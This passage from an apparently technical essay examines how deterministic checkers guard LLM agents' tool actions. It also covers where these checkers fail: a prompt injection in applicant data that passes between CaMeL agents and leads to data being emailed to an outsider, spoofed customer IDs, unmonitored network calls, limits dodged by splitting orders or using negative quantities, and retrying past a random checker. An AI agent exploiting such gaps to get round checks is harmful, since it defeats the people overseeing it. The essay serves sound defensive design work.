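The guarantee holds only if the checker is correct, its information about the state is accurate, and the agent cannot act without passing the check. Even then, the check prevents only the harms that the rule covers.

A short checker is easier to get right. *SAGE* (2026) checks plans for simulated household robots with about 250 lines of handwritten rules that never call a model. CaMeL's interpreter is harder to verify because it runs a subset of Python, whose error handling and changeable data types make programs difficult to analyse in advance, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar design with a formally verified interpreter, and reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences that this more rigorous approach revealed.

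Even a correct checker can reach the wrong answer if the model supplies the facts. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, the cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent enters. If the agent looks up someone else's ticket and copies the owner's number, the comparison succeeds. FORGE avoids this by taking the user's identity from login credentials. Huk's trading rules require a confidence of at least 0.85, but the agent reports its own confidence, so this part of the check is only as reliable as the agent.

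Facts can also become outdated while the model is thinking. Huk's executor therefore looks at the market again just before acting, and aborts if the price has moved by more than 2% since the agent's snapshot. If the executor still used the old price to calculate the order's value, a $50,000 limit would really be a limit of $51,000. (A restored agent has the same problem with old permissions.)

An agent may also be able to act without going through the checker. FORGE can't stop a program that opens its own network connection outside the monitored functions. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE didn't check the agent's final reply to the user. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the only remaining successes were attacks that aimed solely to influence that reply.

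Injected instructions can also get through when several agents work together, even if each one has its own checker. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained a hidden instruction to email everything to an outsider. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and so planned and sent the email to the outsider. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the text lost its "untrusted" tag when it passed from one to the next. The paper's extension to CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, but agents using it complete fewer tasks.

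### Gaps in the rules

A rule may be correct in every case it covers and still allow the same damage in another way. Huk's limit blocks a $40 million order, but the limit alone would allow 800 orders of $50,000 each. A limit on the running total would prevent this. CaMeL's rules about where a value came from don't test whether the value makes sense. For agents that maintain industrial machines, *ConfGuard* (2026) compares each value with a physical model of the machine. The paper suggests using both kinds of check together, since they reject different calls.

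Some requirements are hard to express as code. One of the airline rules forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers could block the compensation tool until the customer writes the word "compensation". Code can enforce this exactly, but it isn't quite the same rule, because the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay".

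Developers can use a model to translate written policies into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that these translations are usually well formed but often change the policy's meaning. A deterministic checker will then enforce the wrong rule exactly as written. Batole (2026), in *RefineAct*, had software derive rules and check each action against them, which reduced the share of tasks with failures from 77% to 39%.

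Even a complete set of sensible rules allows some wrong plans. Suppose a customer asks for "the 5/6 flight to Rome", meaning June 5, and the agent books May 6. This booking breaks no rule. CaMeL would trust the date because it came from the customer's message. The flight exists, the price is below the limit, the card belongs to the customer, and the agent followed the steps in the required order. A confirmation screen with the month written out would help if the customer read it, but the Citigroup trader dismissed the alerts, which suggests that people often don't read them.

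Such plans are common, at least with weaker models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 of the tasks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both allowed a plan that failed to do what the user wanted, and in another 17 they both blocked the plan. To catch more of the wrong plans, CaMeLoT can have a model list the actions that a request requires and then check that the plan includes them. The list was exactly right for 85 of the 97 tasks. This check wouldn't help with the flight to Rome, because both plans book a flight.

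### Random errors and fixed gaps

Like the earlier executor that split its orders at random, a checker can limit harm without being deterministic, as long as its random errors don't let bad plans through. For example, it might refuse any plan that it can't prove safe within one second. It could then allow a plan on an idle machine but refuse the same plan on a busy one.

Two checkers each allow 1% of bad plans. The first errs at random, independently on each check, while the second is deterministic and always allows the same 1%. If 2% of requests lead to a bad plan and the agent submits each plan once, both checkers let through a bad plan in one request out of 5,000. The table shows where they differ.

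| Situation | Random errors | Fixed gap |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen bad plan, submitted once | 1% get through | 1% get through |
| The same plan, submitted up to 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| A bad plan that got through before, submitted again | 1% | 100% |
| A bad plan that must pass three checks in a row | 0.0001% | 1% |

The second row follows from 1 − 0.99^100. It matters because agents often retry after a refusal, and an agent that keeps resubmitting a bad order will probably get it past the random checker eventually. With the fixed gap, resubmitting a refused order doesn't help, but an attack that works once keeps working, as it does with a fixed planner.

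The advantage of a fixed gap is that engineers can find it and close it for good. Suppose a checker allows any sale for which

quantity × price ≤ 2,000

and the broker's software treats a negative sale as a purchase. A plan to sell −1,000 shares at $190 passes, because −190,000 is less than 2,000, and the broker buys $190,000 worth of shares. An engineer might never think of testing a negative number. But she can ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, for any order that the checker allows and that moves more than $2,000. It might return −11 shares. After she adds the condition that the quantity must be positive, the solver can prove that no such order exists at any price. The proof covers every plan that any model could propose. Progent uses a solver in a related way, to ensure that a change to its rules can't allow new actions without approval, as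 *Where Agent Defenses Fail* explains.

As in other testing, determinism helps because the checker's answer depends only on the plan and the stated facts. With the one-second limit, the engineer might not know whether the checker rejected a plan because it broke the rule or because time ran out.

Deterministic inference would give a model-based checker the same repeatability, but not a short rule that an engineer could read or give to a solver. The checker would make the same errors on the same plans every time, and engineers would not know in advance which plans those were. The more consistent of Khatchadourian's two gates had this problem, often repeating the same wrong answer.

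Model-based checks are still useful for rules that code can't express, such as whether a customer has really asked for compensation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. Code checks the state of the tools, while a model estimates whether the action fits the conversation, and the system compares that estimate with a threshold. The paper cautions that such estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate. A developer can keep the code's guarantee by giving the model only the power to refuse:

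allow = (code allows) and (model allows)

When every action must pass the code's check before it runs, the model's mistakes in judging plans can block good ones or miss bad ones that the code would have allowed anyway, but they can't override the code's spending limit.
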